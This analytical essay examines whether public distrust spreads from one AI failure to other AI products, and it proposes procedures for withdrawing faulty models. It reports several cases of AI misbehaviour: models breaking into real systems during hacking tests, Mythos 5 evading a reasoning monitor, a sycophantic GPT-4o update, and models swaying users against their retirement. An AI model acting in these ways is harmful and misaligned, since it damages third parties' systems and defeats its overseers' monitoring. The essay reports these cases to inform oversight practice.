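In 2016 Arkansas used an algorithm to recalculate home care hours for its disabled residents. It cut the hours of Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, from 56 a week to 32. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, gave 205 people a version of this news story, and told half of them that a person had made the decision instead of an algorithm. Those who had read about the algorithm then rated how likely an algorithm in Kentucky was to get such calculations wrong, and the others rated a person doing the same job there.

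This was one of 13 studies with 3,724 participants in total. In the four studies below, participants rated the likelihood of failure from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely).

| Type of decision | Participants | Another algorithm | Another person | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 205 | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| Social security benefits | 300, matched to the US population | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
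| Fraud checks | 202 with a background in technology | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
| Unemployment benefits | 502 | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |

The effect size is the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. An effect size of 0.35 means that about 60% of the time, a randomly chosen participant who had read about an algorithm would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen one who had read about a person. If the kind of decision-maker made no difference, that figure would be 50%.

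Every group in these studies read about a failure, so some of the gap could come from participants already believing that algorithms make more mistakes than people. In the unemployment study, Longoni and colleagues told all participants that 35% to 40% of such calculations are wrong. This reduces the problem but does not remove it, because they did not give separate rates for algorithms and people.

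In *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024), 720 participants read about an office assistant that was either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software as an excuse for late work, and its colleagues got into trouble. In the other, it installed ordinary software by the normal procedure. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely such assistants in general were to behave immorally.

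The bad chatbot raised the rating for chatbot assistants from 2.74 to 3.93, and the bad human raised the rating for human assistants from 2.67 to 3.49. The two increases did not differ significantly, so this experiment found spillover but no double standard.

The double standard also appeared in a second experiment, with 684 people. This time the assistant was named Ezal, and participants rated "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general". When Ezal was an AI, its misconduct raised the immorality rating of AIs from 2.51 to 3.61. When Ezal was human, the rating of humans rose only from 4.05 to 4.15.

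Even then, participants thought AIs less likely than humans to behave immorally. They may also have had good reason to treat the two groups differently, because someone who has known hundreds of people learns almost nothing about humanity from one bad human assistant, but may know so little about AI that one example matters. A fairer test would compare AIs with an unfamiliar group of people. Manoli and colleagues also measured moral judgements, but a person can disapprove of a chatbot and still use it.

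Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) found in *One Bad Apple* that seeing one algorithm perform badly made people more averse to unrelated algorithms.

### Why people group AI systems together

Psychologists have long known that people see more variety in groups they belong to than in groups they don't. Longoni and colleagues think this explains their results. In the unemployment study, participants rated algorithms doing such work 5.60 out of 7 for similarity to one another, and people doing it 4.46. This difference statistically accounted for about 70% of the gap in expected failures between algorithms and people. But participants answered the similarity questions after predicting the failure, so some may have chosen answers that justified their prediction.

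A further experiment, with 403 people, is better evidence. Some participants read that different states use different contractors and that the resulting algorithms have little in common. For them, the gap between algorithms and people shrank from 0.89 points to 0.19 and was no longer statistically significant. But they also read that these algorithms would be hard to put in one group, which came close to telling them the answer. People would probably be more doubtful if a company said the same about its own product after a rival's failure.

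People with a background in technology generalised from one AI's failure to other AIs about as much as everyone else, and so did people who scored well on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms.

In *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the main finding in four new experiments but explained it differently. They argue that people see AI as inflexible and unable to learn from its errors. Both explanations could be true, but they suggest different remedies. If people think all AI systems are alike, a rival should explain how its system differs. If they think AI can't learn, the developer of the failed system should show that it has corrected the fault.

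Generalising from one AI failure to other systems is sometimes justified. People who suspected other developers' models after OpenAI disclosed its test break-in were right, as Anthropic, Meta and Google later confirmed. Longoni and colleagues argued that generalising was a mistake in the case they studied, because different agencies and contractors had built the government systems separately.

The kind of failure probably matters as well. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) reproduces the abstract of a study that found people infer too much when an AI fails at something humans find easy. In a field experiment, users of an AI that gave parenting advice drew strong conclusions from some unhelpful answers but not from others that were equally unhelpful, depending on how closely the answers resembled what a human might say. A silly mistake could therefore reduce trust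 in a developer more than a serious one that looks difficult to avoid.

### Results that limit the effect

When a human works with an AI, people may blame the human for a failure. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), 219 people judged a technician who had an AI assistant. A poor performance lowered trust in the technician on all three measures but had no significant effect on trust in the AI. The researchers did not test whether the two effects differed, and the experiment may have been too small to detect some loss of trust in the AI.

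Longoni and colleagues found a similar result in an experiment with 304 people. After reading about one algorithm's failure, participants rated the chance of error at 5.39 for another algorithm that worked alone and 4.30 for one that only assisted a human. Human supervision may therefore protect AI's reputation even if the human can't catch its mistakes.

Distrust can also fade. *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use* followed people who received advice over several days. They relied less on an inaccurate algorithm than on an equally inaccurate human, but this difference was largest at the start and then tended to shrink. The study looked only at reliance on the adviser that had made the mistakes, so it cannot show whether distrust of other algorithms fades in the same way.

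### When a rival gains from a recall

A product's failure can also send its customers to competitors. Researchers have measured this effect in car sales, but not yet in sales of AI products.

In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had cheated on emissions tests. Many buyers who gave up on Volkswagen chose another German car as the nearest substitute, which brought the other German makers about $22 billion in sales, according to an INSEAD Knowledge article by one of the researchers who studied the scandal. But other buyers began to avoid German cars altogether, because the other makers' similarity to Volkswagen made them suspect too, and this effect was stronger. Bachmann and colleagues, in *Firms and Collective Reputation*, estimated that it lowered the value buyers placed on the other makers' cars by an average of $2,057 per car and reduced those makers' annual sales by 34.6%.

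The market position of the failed brand matters too. In *Halo (Spillover) Effects in Social Media*, the marketing researchers Borah and Tellis followed online comments about 48 car models during a series of recalls. Complaints about one model increased complaints about others. This effect was strongest between brands from the same country, and it was stronger from a dominant brand to a smaller one than the reverse. If AI follows this pattern, a failure of ChatGPT, by far the most widely used chatbot in the United States, would harm other developers most.

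People also generalise less when they blame a company than when they blame an algorithm. Longoni and colleagues described the same benefits error to 299 people, but attributed it to an algorithm, a person or a brand. Participants rated the chance that another of the same kind would fail at 5.14 for algorithms, 4.46 for people and 4.21 for brands. This may help explain why distrust spread less among robotaxi companies, which passengers knew by name, than among IUDs. It also suggests that a headline about "AI" would harm competitors more than one about a named company.

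A competitor might try to protect itself by denying that it has the same fault. Roehm and Tybout (2006), in *When Will a Brand Scandal Spillover and How Should Competitors Respond?*, found that a denial helped a brand that customers already suspected, but made customers think worse of a brand they did not suspect.

Most carmakers seem to advertise less after a rival's recall. Fang, Astvansh and colleagues (2024) studied 62 car brands after a 2014 recall and found that rivals cut their advertising by half on average, as one of the researchers explained in Bizcommunity.

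A denial also has to be true. After Toyota recalled cars with faulty accelerators in 2010, General Motors offered incentives to buyers who wanted peace of mind, although some of the brands it was advertising used the same pedal. Anthropic would have made a similar mistake in July 2026 if it had responded to OpenAI's announcement by saying that Claude had never broken into a real system, because its own records would have shown three days later that this was false.

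### Americans distrust AI and use it more

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026. Forty per cent expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16% a positive one, according to Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026). About six in ten had little or no confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly. Yet 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024.

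The use of ChatGPT alone has grown every year, as Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026) records.

| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18% | 33% | 21% | 13% | 4% |
| 2024 | 23% | 43% | 27% | 17% | 6% |
| 2025 | 34% | 58% | 41% | 25% | 10% |
| 2026 | 44% | 61% | 55% | 37% | 19% |

Between the last two surveys, the Raine family and several others sued OpenAI over deaths they blamed on ChatGPT. ChatGPT's share of users still rose by ten percentage points, though the lawsuits may have slowed this growth.

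However, these figures would not easily show people giving up on a product. Until 2025, Pew asked whether people had "ever used" ChatGPT, so someone who tried it once and then deleted it still counted as a user. Pew changed the question in 2026, which also makes the latest increase less certain.

People's attitudes to AI were a poor predictor of whether they used it. Adults under 30 used ChatGPT the most and were also the most likely to expect harm from AI. Using AI and fearing it can be consistent, since a student can find a chatbot useful for an essay and still fear its effect on the job market.

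Some answers about trust may depend more on politics than on AI. Between 2024 and 2026, the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. Over the same period, the share of Republicans who lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI fell from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats rose 20 points to 74%. A researcher who saw only the national rise from 62% to 67% might wrongly attribute it to an AI incident.

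Pew finished its survey on 23 February, before the government's order against two Claude models and before any developer had disclosed a break-in, so the survey cannot show how the public reacted to either.

### The ChatGPT uninstalls of February 2026

The best-known change in use after a named event came five days later, after OpenAI announced an agreement with the US Department of Defense on Friday 27 February. On Saturday, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from the day before, according to estimates by the market research firm Sensor Tower. eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* reported that downloads fell by 13% that day and by another 5% on Sunday. Sam Altman admitted that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" the announcement and promised to amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of Americans.

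The 295% figure is genuine, but it means only that about four times as many people deleted the app on Saturday as on Friday, and the coverage doesn't give Friday's number. If one user in 1,000 deleted it on Friday, for example, about four in 1,000 did on Saturday. ChatGPT still had 250.5 million daily mobile users worldwide after the backlash, according to ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI’s defense partnership sparks backlash*. Figures for one weekend also can't show how many people later reinstalled the app or kept using the website.

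The episode is some evidence against spillover to other AI products. ContentGrip reports that traffic to Claude's website grew by 43% in a month, compared with an average of about 12% a month over a year in which it grew by nearly 300%. Some of the new visitors may have come for other reasons, but people who were angry with OpenAI evidently did not reject chatbots in general.

But they were objecting to a company's decision, not to a fault in its model. They also had an obvious alternative, because the government had recently excluded Anthropic from such work. If a chatbot had injured people, users would have had more reason to wonder whether other chatbots could do the same.

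### What would reveal a lasting effect

In most of the experiments, participants gave their opinion moments after reading a short text about an invented or unfamiliar system. *The AI Double Standard* leaves open whether the effect would last for weeks or months. Most of the fall in IUD use came eight years or more after Robins suspended sales of the Shield, so steady use of AI in the months after an incident is weak evidence that use won't fall later.

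That fall also depended on decisions by insurers, manufacturers and doctors, which an experiment with consumers cannot measure. For AI, researchers would need to track the price of liability insurance, which products companies withdraw, and how many employers, schools and hospitals stop using AI systems.

Researchers would also need to follow the same people from before an incident until several years after it and record which AI products each person used. If distrust had spread, people who had heard about the incident would use other companies' AI products less than similar people who had not, and the gap would last at least a year. Because people who follow the news also differ in other ways, comparing countries with heavy and light coverage of the incident would be a useful check.

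Developers already hold much of this information, but each sees only its own customers. OpenAI, for example, can't tell whether someone who stops using ChatGPT has moved to Claude or given up on AI. An independent researcher would need records from several companies to find out.

Ordinary opinion surveys are too small to detect modest effects. With about 5,000 people in each of two surveys, a change of less than two percentage points could easily be chance, even though two points is more than five million American adults. Growth in AI use can also hide a loss. If an incident kept five million people from trying AI while ten million others started, the total would still rise. Researchers would therefore have to estimate how fast use would have grown without the incident.

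## How a developer should withdraw a faulty AI system

A developer should decide before release what would make it withdraw a model. If it withdraws one, it should tell users exactly which access is ending and what went wrong. Much of the evidence for this comes from companies that did the opposite. The table measures each delay from the first internal warning that later became public, if there was one.

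| | Dalkon Shield | Cruise robotaxi | GPT-4o update | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Test break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | String that could carry bacteria | Software misread a collision | Excessive agreement with users | Narrow jailbreak, seriousness disputed | Models attacked real systems |
| First internal warning | June 1970 | October 2023, six hours after the crash | April 2025, before release | None known; Amazon found the jailbreak | OpenAI: May 2026. Anthropic: 23 July 2026 |
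| Time to suspension | 4 years | 3 weeks | No separate step | No separate step | Anthropic halted its hacking tests the same day |
| Time to recall | 14 years | 5 weeks | Rollback finished 5 days after release began | Same day as the government's letter | No recall |
| Who told the public | Robins in part, then doctors and courts | Forbes | Users, then OpenAI | Anthropic | Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic, among others |
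| Legal result by December 2026 | Bankruptcy; trust paid $2.76 billion | $2.1 million in penalties; permits suspended | 33 coordinated lawsuits pending over ChatGPT in general | Export controls lifted after 18 days | American subpoenas; European investigations in preparation |
| Effect on the category | IUD use collapsed, mostly after 1982 | Waymo kept growing | Chatbot use kept rising | Not measured | Not measured |

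The dates of the first warnings are less reliable for the AI cases than for the Dalkon Shield. Claimants' lawyers spent years extracting Robins's memos, while most of what outsiders know about the AI cases comes from accounts that the companies wrote or paid for. If the GPT-4o lawsuits reach trial, they may turn up the earlier warnings that some of the families allege.

Comparing 14 years with five days also exaggerates the difference in willingness to withdraw a product, because a clinician had to remove each Shield. The Claude models went offline on a government order, with no reported victim, so that case is evidence about recall procedures but little evidence of how developers respond to injuries. The break-ins happened during tests, and the released models stayed available. The last row is the weakest comparison, because IUD use fell most steeply eight years or more after the suspension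 and the oldest of these AI cases is only three years old.

### What a day of delay costs

If a chatbot has a billion conversations a day and gives one harmful reply per million conversations, each day of delay in withdrawing it means 1,000 more harmful replies. Five days, the length of the GPT-4o episode, would mean 5,000, and the three weeks that Cruise took to pause its cars would mean 21,000.

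A fault this rare is hard to find before release. A test of 10,000 conversations would have about a 1% chance of producing at least one harmful reply, and the developer would need about three million conversations for a 95% chance. Some faults will therefore appear only after the public starts using the model.

Switching the chatbot off also takes away its helpful replies. Suppose 10,000 of these a day prevent a comparable harm, for example by persuading someone to see a doctor. A shutdown would then prevent 1,000 harms a day but allow 10,000 others. If an older model without the fault could give 95% of the same help, only 500 harms a day would go unprevented, and the withdrawal would be worthwhile. The break-even point is 90%, so having a good replacement ready may matter as much as acting quickly.

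Warnings can also be false. If replacing the model means losing 500 helpful replies a day, doing so while engineers investigate is worthwhile only when the warning is more likely than not to be right. If a narrower measure would stop the same harm and lose only 50 a day, a 5% chance that the warning is right is enough. A developer should therefore act on weak evidence when a partial measure would lose few helpful replies, and keep a full shutdown for stronger evidence or much worse harms.

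Filters are one such measure, but they interrupt a lot of harmless use when the harm is rare. A filter that caught 99% of the harmful replies and wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 1,000 would stop 990 harmful replies a day and interrupt about a million harmless conversations. Anthropic accepted this kind of trade-off with Fable 5, deliberately setting the model's classifiers to block requests that were probably harmless, with a wider safety margin than in any earlier launch. It sent blocked requests to an older model, so each false alarm disrupted the user less than a refusal would have.

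### Keep early warnings and make someone answer them

Robins had warnings about the string and about infected pregnancies, but nobody had the job of connecting them. In June 2026, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert, but the staff on duty let the test continue.

A developer could require someone who does not run the product to answer every safety warning in writing by a fixed date. Under such a rule, the Dalkon Shield's maker would have had to reply to Thad Earl's letter about septic miscarriages. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposes giving this work to a permanent security team like those that watch company networks for intruders.

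A company's written warnings can become evidence against it. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, proposes a 13-step procedure for withdrawing AI systems, which includes preserving the systems' outputs and naming an officer responsible for any remaining harm. Frimpong concedes that companies following it would have to create the records their opponents would most want. A company that did so voluntarily would also take on a burden that its competitors avoided. Frimpong therefore expects the procedure to work only if regulators or large customers demand it and the law partly protects honest reports.

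The number of warnings is another problem. The FDA once fell almost two years behind on malfunction reports, and a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could produce far more. One way to choose which warnings to act on is by how easy the remedy is. Robins could easily have shared Earl's advice about pregnant women while it checked his cases.

### Decide in advance what would stop the model

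After its executives decided not to ground the fleet, Cruise spent about three weeks working out whether and when the fault could recur, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023). It finished on 23 October and only then began to assess the safety risk, while its driverless cars were still on the road.

A condition set in advance could have reversed that order. For example, Cruise could have agreed to pause driverless service whenever a car's own actions made an injury worse, until engineers had explained why. The drawback is that a very rare event could take a fleet off the road even if it is safer than human drivers overall.

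O'Brien and colleagues wanted developers to set such triggers before release, some automatic and some left to human judgement. They also listed measures short of a shutdown, such as blocking particular users, limiting how often people use the model, removing a feature or forbidding risky applications. A developer can also keep a list of essential customers, such as emergency services, who retain access when others lose it. The proposal concerned catastrophic risks, such as help with making a biological weapon, but most of these measures would suit lesser faults too.

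O'Brien and colleagues noted that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. They worried that companies would hesitate to withdraw a model once many customers depended on it. They were partly right, since OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025 but restored it within days when users protested.

Practice had not caught up three years later. *Beyond Training* (2026) looked for documented procedures for limiting access, suspending a customer, retiring a model with notice and shutting down a whole platform in a catastrophe. It found four vendors that partly offered them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes responses to AI incidents as "fragmented and sometimes improvised" and calls for practice exercises and tested plans for developers, their customers and regulators.

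Fixed triggers miss faults that nobody expected, as when OpenAI had no release test for flattery. They can also force a shutdown over something minor, which is how Anthropic saw the order against Fable 5. A developer therefore also needs a named person who can stop a model on judgement alone, including on vague unease like that reported by OpenAI's testers.

Customers have to agree in advance that a developer may restrict or withdraw a model. O'Brien and colleagues recommended writing the right to restrict a model into contracts, and *Beyond Training* reports that Google's cloud service has special terms for revoking access to some advanced models, including Mythos and Fable. But a presidential memorandum of June 2026, quoted by Just Security, tells American national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on. This protects soldiers from losing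 a tool mid-mission, but it also means that a developer might be unable to recall a dangerously faulty system from the military.

### Say exactly which access is ending

Robins said in 1974 that it would stop selling the Dalkon Shield, but it reassured women who already had one instead of warning them. A developer withdrawing an AI system should tell new and existing users what each group should do.

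Google's removal of its Gemma model shows how easily people can misunderstand a partial withdrawal. Senator Marsha Blackburn complained in 2025 that Gemma had invented an accusation against her and supported it with links to news stories that did not exist. VentureBeat reported that Google announced on 31 October that it was removing the model from AI Studio, its website for developers, "to prevent confusion". According to Android Authority, Google had seen non-developers asking Gemma factual questions there, a use it had never intended.

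Developers could still use the same model through Google's programming interface (API), and anyone could download its weights, according to *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint*. The entry in an international database of AI incidents is nevertheless titled *Google Suspends Gemma AI After Defamation Incident Involving U.S. Senator*, which could suggest that Google had switched the model off everywhere.

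Closing the website was a reasonable first step, because its casual users were the most likely to believe an invented story. Google also confirmed that the API remained open. But closing the website did not correct the model's tendency to invent facts, and a clear notice would have listed all three ways of getting the model and warned about the fault in each. When a fault is useful to criminals, however, such a list also helps them find a copy.

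Notice periods suit planned retirements but are harder to recommend for a dangerous fault. Software companies often mark a feature as obsolete and suggest alternatives before they remove it, and *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) draws on this practice in discussing AI models. OpenAI warns business customers by email and on a web page before it retires a model. In the example above, giving 15 days' notice would result in 15,000 more harmful replies.

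Losing a model without notice also harms people. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), Lai's study of the GPT-4o protests, describes users who had spent a long time learning the model's quirks and building their work around it. A developer withdrawing a model in a hurry could at least keep users' saved conversations available and offer a replacement at once. But it should be careful about treating protests as proof that a model is safe. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement.

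A restored model may also give wrong answers about its own withdrawal, because the events happened after its training. Anthropic dealt with this by adding a notice to Claude's instructions. The notice, which Willison (2026) reproduced in August, contains the dates of the export controls and an instruction to confirm the suspension if asked.

### Tell regulators and find the people already affected

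Cruise planned to show regulators a video and wait for questions. It should have told them in their first conversation that its car had dragged a pedestrian. A developer should likewise disclose the worst fact it knows at the start, separate facts from guesses, and correct its account as it learns more.

Anthropic set a better example in handling the break-ins that happened during its hacking tests. It stopped all the tests the day it found the first signs of a break-in, and contacted the affected organisations before it told the public. Warning victims first gives them time to secure their systems before other attackers read about the weakness. The announcement probably attracted regulators, which is a reason not to copy Anthropic, but a broader legal duty to report would reduce that disadvantage.

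A public announcement does not reach everyone. After moving to Colorado in 1974, Loretta Tetuan went to an Army clinic about heavy bleeding. As Allegrucci recounts, a nurse advised her to have her IUD removed because of the bleeding but did not mention infection. A direct warning from Robins could have helped then, and again when she saw two other doctors in 1978 and 1979.

Even now, the law may require only a warning. In 1993 the Supreme Court of Kansas, which had upheld Tetuan's award, ruled that manufacturers have a limited duty to warn about life-threatening dangers they could not have foreseen at the time of sale. It found no duty under the state's common law to recall or refit the product, according to LexPlug's *Patton v. Hutchinson Wil-Rich Manufacturing Co*. Under such a rule, a developer could warn users about a faulty model and leave it running.

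AI developers often have records that can identify the people affected, which Robins lacked. In Anthropic's larger search for break-ins, software narrowed the test records to 9.2 million before Claude reviewed them. A developer could search for harmful replies in the same way and notify each person who received one. But a developer should not treat an empty result as proof that nobody was harmed, because Anthropic's first, smaller search missed an incident.

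Searching private conversations to find the people who need a warning is intrusive, and an email about someone's suicidal thoughts might be seen by a parent or an employer. Showing the warning inside the chat would reduce that risk. A developer also can't contact people who use its model through another company's app, so its contracts should require that company to pass warnings on.

### Pay for the remedy without settling the injury

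In 1980 Robins advised doctors to remove every remaining Shield but refused to pay for the removals. Thousands of women filed claims once it offered to pay in 1984, and some of them would surely have come forward earlier if Robins had paid from the start.

The equivalent costs for AI include refunds, moving businesses to another model and repairing computer systems the model damaged. A developer can estimate most of these and pay them quickly. Rule 409 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence prevents claimants from using an offer to pay medical expenses as proof of liability, but it does not cover other kinds of payment.

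Compensation for an injury differs from a refund or repair because the developer may dispute in good faith that its model caused the injury. If OpenAI paid every family that blamed ChatGPT for a suicide, it would pay for some deaths that would have happened anyway. But a company can also use a quick payment to settle a serious claim for too little, which was a risk with the $725 that most Shield claimants accepted. A developer should therefore pay for refunds and repairs without asking people to give up the right to sue.

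### Publish the cause, or a test if the cause is unknown

An AI developer that publishes the cause of a failure helps people distinguish the faulty product from its competitors' products. Robins could have done this by explaining what was wrong with the Dalkon Shield's string. OpenAI did it well in its account of the GPT-4o update, where it named the training signal involved and the missing test, so other developers could check whether they had made the same mistake.

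Explanations can also be wrong. Anthropic published an explanation of its break-ins within a week and withdrew it in September. It then wrote that it should not have made "such strong claims about what Claude believed" based on the model's own statements. Anthropic could have announced the break-ins just as quickly and described the cause as unknown.

The cause of some AI faults may stay unknown. Anthropic examined its training data for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single root cause. But it did create a test based on the break-in, which simulated a similar exercise. In that test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

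These results come from one company's models in a simulation, and 30% is not reassuring. If other developers ran the same test and published their results, customers would have a separate risk estimate for each product, which IUD users lacked until 1983. However, developers could train their models to pass a published test without making them safer in other situations.

### Bring the model back in stages

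Tysabri returned to the market with a register of every patient, which helped doctors learn who was at risk. Cruise restarted gradually, with human safety drivers in its cars.

Bringing a system back in stages lets a developer check a repair while few people are exposed. If the repaired chatbot handled 1% of a billion daily conversations and the old fault remained, it would give about ten harmful replies a day. After three days and 30 million conversations without a harmful reply, the developer could be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in ten million.

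This works only if the developer can recognise a harmful reply. The people who tried the GPT-4o update before its release liked it, and their approval hid the fault. Automated monitors have also failed. Anthropic found that a new monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. Another Anthropic monitor, which blocks actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour in tests. A model returning to service therefore needs checks on its actions as well as its written reasoning.

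OpenAI has promised to let volunteers try some updates early. O'Brien and colleagues suggested that a developer could keep a model offline until independent reviewers approve its return. This takes longer, and customers lose the service in the meantime. Outside review would be most useful when people no longer trust the developer's own tests, as happened with Cruise.

### What a developer cannot take back

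O'Brien and colleagues excluded open models from their proposal because the developer can't enforce restrictions on them. Websites such as Hugging Face can remove a faulty model's files. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such removal as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but anyone who has already saved a copy can keep using it and share it again. The developer can publish a repaired version but can't make anyone install it.

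Modified copies are even harder to find. People fine-tune open models (train them further for a new purpose), and each new version may keep the original fault under a different model name. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. A warning from the original developer won't influence users who want the fault.

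Developers therefore have the best chance to limit the damage before they publish a model's weights. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that developers of the most advanced open models first offer them only through a controlled service, and publish the weights once enough time has passed without substantial harm. This delays the benefits of open models, one of which is that nobody can switch them off overnight. Allied governments complained about this kind of sudden cutoff when they lost access to Mythos.

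Withdrawing a model also does not undo what it has already done. Programs it wrote will keep running, security flaws included, and payments it made will not be returned automatically. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents that keep a memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to reverse an agent's actions. Reversal is difficult mostly because it depends on things outside the agent. A developer can delete a false entry from the agent's memory, but recovering money depends on a bank or the recipient. Developers should therefore log each consequential action as it happens and require a person's approval for irreversible ones, even though this makes the agent slower.

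Faulty decisions about people can do the most lasting harm. From 2013 to 2019 the Dutch tax authority flagged childcare benefit claims as possible fraud using an algorithm that treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. Frimpong reports that officials wrongly accused about 26,000 families, many of whom had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Youth protection services removed children from their homes in more than 1,600 cases. The government resigned in January 2021, over a year after the authority stopped using the algorithm. Official reports that year indicated that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

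Officials made many of the harmful decisions, so the algorithm was only part of the cause. Switching it off did not return anyone's money or remove a false accusation from a family's file. Frimpong's procedure would require an organisation to save the system's past decisions before shutting it down, look for its labels in current records, and let people challenge its decisions about them. The Dutch families needed all three steps, though no organisation has yet tested the full procedure.
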